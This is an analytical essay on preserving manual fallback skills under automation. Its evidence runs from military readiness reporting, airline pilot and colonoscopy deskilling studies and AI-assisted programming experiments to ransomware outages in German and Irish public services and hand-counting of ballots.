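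Pace's answer is a good defence of the restart, since it would be absurd to fly paratroopers across the country and then send them home because of a computer simulation. But it defends the later days only as practice. The command also wanted to use them as evidence that its new concepts worked, which was impossible once Red had to lose. Organisers can get both practice and evidence if they record the first result before restarting and then list every restriction they add. The most valuable finding was probably the second day's discovery that a weaker enemy who avoids radio can surprise an expensive fleet.

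### Training that happened on paper

Most readiness information comes from forms on which officers certify that their units have completed the required training, not from drills. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) argue that US Army officers routinely sign such forms knowing them to be false.

A 2002 study at the Army War College found that company commanders had 256 days a year available for training and 297 days of mandatory requirements. A perfectly organised company could complete 86 percent of the requirements, with no time for anything else its commander thought important. The figure may be slightly too low, since one day in the field can sometimes satisfy two requirements. But ten years later the Army's inspector general looked at companies preparing to deploy in 16 locations and found none where they could complete everything.

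A commander in that position can either admit that his unit has fallen short, which the Army seldom accepts, or report something untrue. Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. The officers usually first insisted that they had never filed a false report, but after about twenty minutes they began to use phrases such as "checking the box" and then to give examples. One captain said that a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each man's name. Another unit met its quarterly requirement for training on sexual assault with a one-sentence radio message.

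The practice went beyond online courses. For months, one captain reported that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, though he knew they would all break down if he were told to move them the next day. Other officers had to rate the foreign forces they advised. One colonel said these ratings fell when a new American unit arrived and rose as it prepared to leave, following the Americans' rotation schedule more closely than any change in the foreign forces' ability.

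Discussions like these can't show what share of Army reports is false, because the officers were not a random sample and the researchers pressed them until they gave examples. More telling evidence comes from staff officers at the Pentagon, who said they did not believe the compliance data they received. One recalled supplying the same sort of data himself. An honest report from a well-trained company therefore carries no more weight than a false one from its neighbour, and a general has to find out some other way which of the two can fight.

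Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements and accepting an honest report of 85 percent, which is close to what the 2002 count implied was possible. The Army did some of this in 2018, when Army Secretary Mark Esper dropped or reduced some mandatory items. One was a travel safety questionnaire. An officer had told Wong and Gerras that soldiers just clicked through it to get their leave approved.

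Accurate records don't help much if nobody acts on them. A month after the McCain collision, the Government Accountability Office told Congress that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, up from 7 percent two years earlier. The Navy knew this, but it had too few ships for its missions and kept sending crews to sea with expired certifications.

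### Surprise, outsiders and what they cost

The captain with the 90 percent figure also described a solution, ordering the vehicles to move the next day. Curtis LeMay ran a similar test in January 1949, soon after he took charge of America's nuclear bombers. His crews had been practising at low altitude, on targets that showed up clearly on radar. He ordered all of them to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from the height they would use in a war. None completed the mission as ordered. His command later relied on inspection teams that landed at a base without warning and told the bomber wing to carry out its war plan.

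Advance notice changes what an inspection measures. By law, a board of independent experts regularly inspects every US Navy ship from top to bottom. *Reserve Sailors Enhance USS Wayne E. Meyer’s INSURV Preparedness* (Yang, 2026) describes how eight reservists joined one destroyer in February 2026 to help it prepare for and complete the inspection. They repaired the air conditioning, helped clean up a major spill, prepared mooring lines and checked life jackets. This work was useful, and a deadline helps to get it done, but the inspectors then saw a ship with eight extra people, so their findings are a poorer guide to the condition of a ship without them. Congress had recognised this problem in 2018, when it required these inspections to take place with minimal notice.

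Outside observers also counter units' tendency to grade themselves kindly. At Fort Irwin, a resident regiment plays the enemy month after month on its home ground and is usually hard for visiting brigades to beat. Experienced officers from outside the visiting brigade follow it around and lead a discussion after each battle about what went wrong. The Army has generally kept the details within the brigade and avoided using them to grade its commander. As with the private reviews between the weapons laboratories, this privacy probably makes people more willing to admit mistakes.

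A readiness drill can't be very gentle, because its purpose is to tell superiors whether a unit can do its job. When a career depends on the score, people find ways to protect the score. Wong and Gerras mention an Air Force base where nearly half the nuclear missile launch officers took part in cheating on an exam or knew about it. One way to avoid this is to write two reports. The first goes up the chain of command and gives the pass or fail result, along with any shortage that only headquarters can fix, such as a lack of steam engineers. The second records who did what and stays with the unit.

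Surprise drills also have drawbacks. Activating a reserve ship without warning takes mariners away from their jobs or their leave, and if this happens often enough, some will look for work ashore, which would worsen the shortage of mariners. Surprise drills can also alarm neighbouring countries. European states have agreed to announce large exercises weeks ahead, but the agreement exempts exercises that the troops themselves aren't told about in advance. In February 2014, Russia ordered a snap exercise of some 150,000 troops near Ukraine while its soldiers were taking over Crimea.

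Organisers can save money and keep most of the surprise by testing part of the fleet at a time, if they choose the ships sensibly. If they activate 16 of 48 ships each year and draw them at random, about 30 percent of the fleet will go three years without a test, since each ship has a two-in-three chance of being missed each year. If they draw only from ships that haven't yet had a turn, every ship sails once in three years, but a crew that has just been tested knows it can relax. Giving most places to ships that are due and a few to ships that have just had their turn works better than either method. Occasional large activations are still necessary, because only they can show whether there are enough crews for all the ships at once.

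## Keeping manual skill while a machine does the daily work

A fading skill is harder to notice when people come to work every day and a machine does the difficult part than when a ship sits in reserve at a pier. An airline pilot can fly 600 hours in a year and spend most of them supervising an autopilot. If the automation fails, the airline depends on a manual fallback, in which people temporarily do the machine's work by hand.

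### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such a fallback may fail. The paper is mostly about factories that run continuous processes, such as chemical plants. She argued that designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but still leave the operators any task they could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and automation has taken away their practice at both.

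Bainbridge observes that an experienced operator controlling a process by hand brings it to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. When the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last adjustment. He also usually takes over because something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, although his own skill has declined.

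To diagnose a fault, operators need to know how the plant behaves and what it is doing now. They learn how it behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge less easily if they seldom use it. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

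Bainbridge thought that monitoring would not keep operators alert. Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Managers might require operators to write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The supervisor whom the operator calls for help may be out of practice too.

Her main remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers dismissed this idea, they would have to provide simulators. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires an accurate one. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for them instead of specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training because they almost never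 have to step in.

The argument applies less to processes that are simple and cheap to stop. Bainbridge accepted that the machine should just stop these. Skilled people are needed mainly where stopping is impossible, as with an aircraft in flight, or very costly.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they taught people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The trainees still controlled the aircraft well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same difference in airline pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

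Researchers put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers counted an error when, for example, a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude or 10 knots from the assigned speed.

| Skill | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes | Result in the simulator |
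|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand, with a display that shows which way to steer | 11 of 16 | Wrong speed on 11 of 48 assignments during the arrival, against 4 of 48 with the autopilot |
| Steering by hand without that display | 2 of 16 | Wrong speed on 7 of 48 assignments during the arrival |
| Navigating without the flight computer | None | 15 of 16 pilots made at least one significant error |
| Recognising puzzling instrument readings | 7 of 16, in airline training | 15 of 16 flew close to a stall when their airspeed readings failed |

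The differences in speed control during the arrival were not statistically significant. Pilots sometimes did better with less help. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the steering display and 2 of 32 without it.

The pilots did much worse at navigation, though they still remembered how to work the old equipment. Fifteen tuned the radio beacon correctly. But four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the landing, and three went below the minimum permitted altitude.

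The researchers also turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and made instruments give false readings. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what it was. When one altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 checked it against the others. When all the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

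About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 percent when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep the skill if they follow what the computer is doing. But inattentive pilots might make more errors even if they had never used a computer, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

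The researchers also had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. They showed that the pilots navigated badly, and inferred that these pilots had once navigated well because all of them reported considerable training in it. The second pilot in the simulator was also told not to point out mistakes, whereas a colleague on a real flight would.

### What regulators ask of airlines

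American and European rules require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or a suitable simulator. Since March 2019, American airlines have also had to give pilots simulator practice in flying slowly by hand, flying departures and arrivals by hand, and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

Most official advice on everyday hand flying is not binding. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for being poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. In November 2022 the FAA published guidance advising airlines to have a policy on manual flying and to train for it.

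The airspeed exercise covers one of the faults that troubled the pilots in the simulator. But counting landings mostly protects control by hand, which was the more durable skill in that experiment, and does little for keeping track of a flight without a computer. That may be reasonable, since airliners carry more than one flight computer and air traffic controllers can guide a lost crew by radar. An airline does not need to preserve every skill that automation has replaced, but it should know which ones it has stopped maintaining.

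### Doctors after the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous. Newer systems use AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6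 to 10.5. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

The result could have other causes. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the system, and differences in patients or season may have affected the result. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have missed more adenomas because they were busier.

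A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which doctors can do without waiting for the laboratory to identify the adenomas.

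| Examinations with at least one such polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they were using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after AI runs from roughly 23 to 31 percent. A fall as large as the Polish one would put the rate just outside that range, but a loss of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

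The less experienced doctors probably kept none of their gain, although they appear to have kept part of it. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and two of those three had the lowest detection rates in the group at the start. If each doctor counts equally, the average detection rate falls slightly, from 31.8 to 30.1 percent. The patients in the last phase were also older, and older patients have more polyps. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change.

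Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital whose system fails for months more than one whose system fails for an afternoon. The Norwegian averages can't show whether the effect wore off, because they would hide a poor first week if the doctors recovered quickly.

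In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unassisted detection rates held steady after AI arrived. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not. But over three years doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Programmers learning something new

The pilots and most of the doctors had mastered their work before the researchers tested them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were just starting to learn a skill. They did the work through a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had little commercial reason to want the result they got.

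In one experiment, 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although four people in the other group failed to finish.

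The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Bainbridge would probably have agreed, since she thought people learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result.

People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways, which the researchers sorted by watching screen recordings.

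| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
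| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious or more able. The table is a reason to test these ways of working, but it doesn't show that a manager could raise scores by prescribing one. The experiment also covered one library and lasted about an hour, so it can't show what participants would remember a month later.

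Across a wider range of studies, the average harm is smaller. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of 1,069 programming students. When the final exam allowed AI, students who had learned with it did much better than those who had learned without it (0.76 standard deviations). When the exam barred AI, the two groups did about equally well (−0.06, confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). Results varied a lot, so one clearly harmful case is not surprising. Most of these students also had weeks of teaching, which may have made up for some of the practice they skipped.

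Tools that do more of the work may harm understanding more. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, and no group worked without AI. The agent users finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. Although they started from better code, they were not much better at extending it afterwards without the agent.

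Designers can also build assistants that teach. Learners using *AI Cosmos* (2026), a workbench meant for learning, gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners with an ordinary assistant. Their advantage over a third group, whose AI system acted as a teacher, was smaller (0.34) and not statistically significant. All three groups used AI, so the results don't show that any of the tools was better than practising alone.

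### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An organisation may describe both a veteran who is out of practice and a recruit who has only ever supervised the machine as "unable to do it by hand". But the veteran needs a refresher, while the recruit needs the original training, taught by someone who can still do the work.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Like those operators, the 747 pilots had manual experience. They had done 73 percent of their flying in aircraft with a flight computer, but had averaged about 4,800 hours in aircraft without one. Even so, nearly all of them made mistakes when they had to navigate without the computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand control may not hold if future pilots get less basic training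 in it.

Daily work does not easily reveal which kind of employee an organisation has. Among the students who used the coding agent, those who had scored poorly on a background quiz produced code as accurate as that of the strongest students, and the difference appeared only when they were questioned about their code. In an automated office, a manager who looks at output could therefore believe, until the machine stops, that a recruit is as capable as a veteran.

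Veterans can hide a decline in manual skill for years by handling the difficult cases. Suppose that 8 percent of staff leave every year and every replacement arrives after automation. After eight years, only about half the staff will have ever done the work by hand, and after twenty years, 19 percent. An organisation that tests its manual fallback in the third year will mostly be testing people trained under the old system, so a good result is weak evidence of how well the fallback would work in the tenth year.

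People can still learn the work when they train with automation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, though, and in the Norwegian trial the less experienced doctors' rates before AI ranged from 22 to 46 percent. With differences that large between individuals, a comparison of six people could easily favour either method by chance.

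*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is a larger but less direct source, which follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users whose practice records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing their own practice. The pattern did not hold for users linked to the teams for two major contests. These contests are held without AI, so the people who qualify may be those who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it. The data are observational, and weaker programmers may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

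None of this research follows people who spent years in an automated job without ever doing the work by hand and then had to take over. The closest evidence comes from students and from programmers using an unfamiliar library, most of whom had written code for at least four years. It is safest to assume that a refresher course will not be enough for a workforce that has never done the job by hand.

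### No known dose

Nobody knows how much manual practice is enough for pilots, doctors or programmers. Bainbridge suggested a short period every shift without saying how short. Casner and colleagues recommend practicing navigation and fault-finding more often but don't say how often. The 1971 experiment showed that four months without any flying was too long for those skills, but not whether an hour a month would have preserved them. The 90-day landing rule is a workable standard for airlines, but it is not a measure of how much practice hand flying in general needs, let alone navigation.

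The Polish figures raise the possibility that people need more unaided practice than is usually proposed. By Osmani's count, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47 percent, without AI after it arrived. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, unaided practice on almost half their patients failed to prevent it. Proposals for reserved cases, the share of real cases that people decide without the automated system to stay in practice, usually set aside far fewer. If the extra workload caused the fall instead, the figures don't show how many cases to reserve.

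More practice may not help if it doesn't exercise the skill that needs keeping. The pilots who steered by hand while following a display still relied on a machine to calculate where to steer, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps their reading of the instruments sharp.

To find out how much unaided work keeps a skill alive, researchers would have to randomly assign people to do different shares of their work unaided, for example none, a tenth or a third, and test them all without the machine a year later. In colonoscopy, they would need about 850 examinations in each group for a good chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points, and about 3,500 for a fall of three. A doctor who does 200 examinations a year could lose six points and be unable to tell the drop from chance, so doctors can't reliably work out for themselves how much unaided work they need.

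Existing records are unlikely to fill the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that datasets covering millions of AI uses contain no measure of learning, and that the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

Researchers would also have to make sure that people worked without the machine. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin got a group that complied only after they switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer who asks staff to do some cases by hand while the software is still open on their screens can expect the same problem.

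## Fallback drills and work still done by hand in public administration

Governments are automating their office work too. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence at 56 federal agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Common uses include summarising text, finding patterns and making predictions, mostly to help officials prepare decisions. In an earlier inventory, more than 100 uses supported agencies that serve the public directly, such as Social Security and the veterans' benefits office (both are examples in the CIO Council's *AI in Action*). The true extent is larger, because OMB's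 *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and doesn't require a separate entry for every common commercial product. The inventory also leaves out ordinary rule-following software, which has calculated benefits for decades, and doesn't show how many cases each system handles.

### A hurricane over Washington

Eagle Horizon, an annual exercise in which US federal agencies rehearse working through a disaster, is mandatory for every department and agency in the executive branch, according to the *Eagle Horizon Fact Sheet*. Agencies used the same format in 2006, before the exercise had that name, when government-wide exercises took place every other year. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, they activated their emergency plans, sent essential staff to alternate offices and performed essential functions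 there.

The Eagle Horizon exercise of May 2018 simulated a hurricane that came ashore in Virginia and passed over Washington with winds of 100 miles an hour. The General Services Administration (GSA), which finds buildings and supplies for the rest of the government, took part. After a catastrophe it would have to rehouse the White House staff and the departments, which is called reconstitution. After an anonymous complaint, GSA's inspector general investigated how the exercise had gone and reported the results in *GSA Office of Mission Assurance 2018 Eagle Horizon Exercise Results* (2020).

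Staff were working from a continuity plan dated 2012. The Washington regional office, which would do most of the rehousing, had lost its alternate site in 2017, so the organisers put it on the ground floor of the headquarters' site. There it had no internet access of its own and no teleconference link to the managers upstairs. Three of the eight evaluators had to drive the vans. During the exercise, a member of the region's emergency team asked "what's reconstitution?", and an evaluator paused the evaluation work to explain.

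The evaluators recorded all this fairly. Their managers then held a meeting that at least three attendees described as a bullying session, and the ratings changed. The official in charge denied directing anyone to change them.

| Rating | Evaluators' report | Report sent to the agency's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges | 15 | 31 |
| Performed with some challenges | 6 | 13 |
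| Performed with major challenges | 11 | 0 |
| Unable to perform | 23 | 3 |
| Not applicable | 1 | 9 |

The share of tasks that staff could not perform fell from 41 percent to 5 percent, although no one had practised. The list of corrections covered shirt sizes and kitchen tidiness but left out the serious failures. The agency accepted the inspector general's recommendations but said that the office concerned disputed many of the findings.

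The exercise worked as a test because it exposed an obsolete plan, a missing building and people who didn't know their emergency role. The organisers of Millennium Challenge had scripted the later days of their war game, whereas GSA's managers let the exercise run and then changed the score. Changing the score may be harder to catch, since everyone who took part can truthfully say that the exercise was realistic. FEMA, the emergency agency that runs Eagle Horizon, encourages evaluators to use its *Continuity Evaluation Tool* over several years to see whether an organisation is improving, but that comparison isn't reliable if managers can change the results for one of the years.

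Even an honest Eagle Horizon exercise would show little about how agencies would manage without automation. GSA's staff moved to another building and tried to do their usual work there, and one of their objectives was to use the agency's reconstitution database. In another year, the U.S. Coast Guard simulated a cyberattack that took its headquarters offline, and passed command to its Pacific Area, whose systems were still running. In both cases the fallback was another place with working computers. At the time of the 2018 exercise, FEMA required eleven capabilities, including lines of succession and alternate locations, but not the ability to do the work without software.

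### Anhalt-Bitterfeld without its records

On 6 July 2021 attackers encrypted the data of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district of 157,000 people in eastern Germany. A spokesperson told Reuters that the administration was "almost completely paralyzed" (Claims Journal's *German Municipality Reports Country’s First ‘Cyber-Catastrophe’* (2021)). Three days after the attack the district declared a disaster, which entitled it to outside help. The federal cybersecurity agency said no German local authority had done this for a cyberattack before.

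The cyberattack stopped the district's email and most of the services residents needed from it. DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021) reported that people were going without services and welfare payments. Parents did not get their benefits, and the vehicle registration office was affected, according to a blog post by the company Myra Security (2021). Cash registers and alarm systems also failed, and the district lost twenty years of official emails, according to DW's *Cyber attack leads to state of emergency* (2023).

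According to GRC World Forums, officials fell back on the telephone, fax and post. This kept the district reachable, but suresecure, the contractor that investigated the attack, said staff could process neither payments nor applications. From 12 July, suresecure built an emergency computer system on site. Myra Security says the district suspended most of its work for almost two weeks. The state of disaster lasted nearly seven months, until the end of January 2022.

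The problem was missing files, not skill fade. The caseworkers had been deciding claims the week before and presumably still knew the rules, so practice at deciding cases would not have helped much. But they couldn't pay a family without knowing its income, its bank account and what it received the previous month. A manual fallback therefore needs a recent copy of the case data that the attackers can't reach, and staff who have practised finding a claimant in it.

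Recovery times vary considerably. Attackers hit Witten, a city in western Germany, later the same year. According to Hasenberg's *Cyberattacke Witten* (2026), the basic systems were back after 14 days, and a substantial number of staff could log in after three weeks. The IT staff worked seven days a week for the first month.

A small authority cannot rely on its neighbours, as the Coast Guard relied on its Pacific Area, if those neighbours use the same supplier. In 2023 a cyberattack on Südwestfalen-IT, a shared provider for local authorities, disabled about 160 specialist applications for its 72 members and affected 1.6 million residents. LokalDirekt's *Ein Jahr nach dem Hackerangriff* reports these figures, along with the provider's claim that it recovered faster than comparable authorities had.

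### Pen and paper in Irish hospitals

The Irish case was much larger and better documented. In the early hours of 14 May 2021, criminals set off ransomware inside the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services and has over 130,000 staff, including staff of organisations it funds. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, payroll, purchasing, email and networked telephones, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned.

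Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper, and spoke in person or communicated by mobile phone, analogue line and fax. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. A week into the crisis, clinicians received a special indemnity, presumably because treating people without their records makes mistakes more likely.

On 20 May the attackers published the key that unlocked the data. Without it, PwC thought, some of the data would probably have been lost for good, because the HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Even with the key, staff had restored only about half the applications a month after the attack. By 21 September they had restored 1,075 of 1,087. This had taken 130 days, compared with an average of 70 for resolving such an incident, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial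 impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

Some of the delay was avoidable. At first the response teams could not concentrate on the most urgent systems because nobody had listed which clinical systems mattered most. Making that list takes a few meetings and no exercise, but an afternoon's drill without computers would probably have shown that it was missing.

PwC judged that the units best equipped to keep treating patients were arguably those that still relied on paper records. It called this a positive feature during the attack but also a sign of how much the health service needed to modernise. Electronic records would improve everyday care, but they would also remove the fallback that had worked best, unless hospitals made an effort to keep staff used to paper.

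The improvised paperwork also created work that continued after the emergency. In December 2021, almost seven months after the attack, PwC was still urging the HSE to reconcile medical data that staff had kept by interim means. A drill that ends when the computers come back on omits this work, which may take longer than the rest.

The Irish attack caused a short outage among staff who still knew their jobs, and some units had never stopped using paper. German and Irish staff had to work around missing information, but nobody had to relearn how to diagnose a patient or judge a claim. The two cases are therefore good evidence of the harm an outage does, but almost no evidence of what would happen in an office where software had made the decisions for fifteen years. It is reasonable to expect such an office to do worse, since it would lack both records and skills.

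### Counting ballots by hand again

Elections come closer to that harder test, because some places have returned to hand counting after years of machines.

By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used voting computers. That October a campaign group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp showed on television that someone with a few minutes' access could swap a machine's chips and change the result. The group also found that radio signals from the machines could reveal how a person had voted. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided in 2008 to return to paper ballots, marked with a red pencil and counted by hand. The country has voted this way since. Software still helps to add up the local totals, but in February 2017, weeks before a parliamentary election, the interior minister announced that officials would do this by hand too, for fear of hacking.

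In some Dutch towns, poll workers had not counted a paper ballot for ten years or more, but Amsterdam had switched to machines only in 2006, so many people elsewhere still knew how. The task is also easy to teach, because each voter makes one choice and the counters sort the ballots by party and then by candidate. The ballots can be unwieldy, though. The 2023 ballot had 26 party lists and was about as wide as a dining table. Roughly 10 million ballots are divided among 10,000 polling stations, so each station has about a thousand to count after voting ends at nine in the evening. If eight people take four hours, each ballot takes just under two minutes of labour. Most of the national result is known by the next morning.

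American ballots take much longer to count by hand, because a single one can contain dozens of contests. In 2023 officials in Mohave County, Arizona, tested whether a hand count could replace their machines. A team of seven took about three minutes per ballot, or 21 minutes of labour, and made 46 errors in 850 ballots. If each ballot had thirty contests, that is about one error in every 550 votes, which is fairly accurate. But the officials estimated that counting 105,000 ballots would take 245 people almost three weeks and cost $1.1 million, and the county kept its machines.

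The accuracy of a hand count depends on the method as well as the people. In a laboratory experiment, Stephen Goggin, Michael Byrne and Juan Gilbert (2012) had small groups count the same ballots in different ways. Groups in which some members read out each vote while others marked a tally were wrong by about half a percent. Groups that sorted the ballots into piles and counted the piles were wrong by up to 2 percent. The Dutch also sort ballots into piles, but they can check the total against the number of people who voted. An old manual procedure may therefore be a poor one, and an organisation that revives hand work should test it against other methods.

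Most American election officials now count ballots by machine and check the results by hand. Since the 1960s, California has required counties to recount by hand the ballots from 1 percent of precincts. In a newer method, the risk-limiting audit, the number of ballots checked depends on how close the election was. Officials draw ballots at random and read them until the sample is strong enough evidence that the reported winner won. If it never is, they count every ballot. The risk limit, α, is the greatest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. In the simplest version, with two candidates and a margin m, the expected number of ballots is about 2 × ln(1/α)/m². With α at 5 percent, a ten-point margin takes about 600 ballots and a one-point margin about 60,000.

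Hand-counting more ballots when the margin is narrow is an efficient way to check an election, but it gives people irregular practice. Hardly anyone handles a ballot after a landslide, and a state may then suddenly need thousands of counters after a close race.

In November 2020, Georgia had to find people to count ballots by hand. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point, and at that margin the sample-size formula would have required an audit to draw some 900,000 ballots one at a time. State officials decided it would be simpler to count all five million by hand, and the counties did most of it in six days. Probably few of the counters had done anything similar before, because Georgia had used paperless touchscreens from 2002 until that year, and most of its voters in that period left no paper ballot to count.

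Georgia's hand counters did well. Their total differed from the machine total by about 0.1 percent statewide, and by 0.73 percent in the worst county. Much of the difference came from several thousand ballots that officials in a few counties had failed to scan or to include in their totals. The hand count thus caught human mistakes in using the machines, although hand counts are often defended as a check against rigged machines.

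Georgia is the best evidence here that a public body can resume manual work after a long gap, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. Counters looked at one contest, every ballot had a right answer that two people could check at a glance, and a newcomer could learn the job in about an hour. Deciding whether someone is too ill to work has none of these advantages. The Dutch and Georgian counts suggest that simple, checkable tasks can safely go unpractised as long as the paper is kept, but they give no reason to think the same of work that requires judgement.

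### The law requires oversight but not practice

No general law appears to require an agency to keep the ability to do its work without an automated system. Several come near it.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Once the rules for such systems apply, Article 14 will require designers to build them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 will require the organisation using a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk.

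The Act requires competence to oversee, which an agency could plausibly provide through a course on how the system works and when it tends to fail. One could argue that these duties also imply manual skill, because someone who can't decide a claim unaided will struggle to notice that the machine has decided one wrongly, and because an agency that suspends its system must do something with the next day's applications. A court might accept the first reason, but these articles don't specify how many people must be able to take over, how fast, or for how long. An agency that stopped its system and let claims pile up for three months might break other laws about prompt decisions, but it would still comply with the Act.

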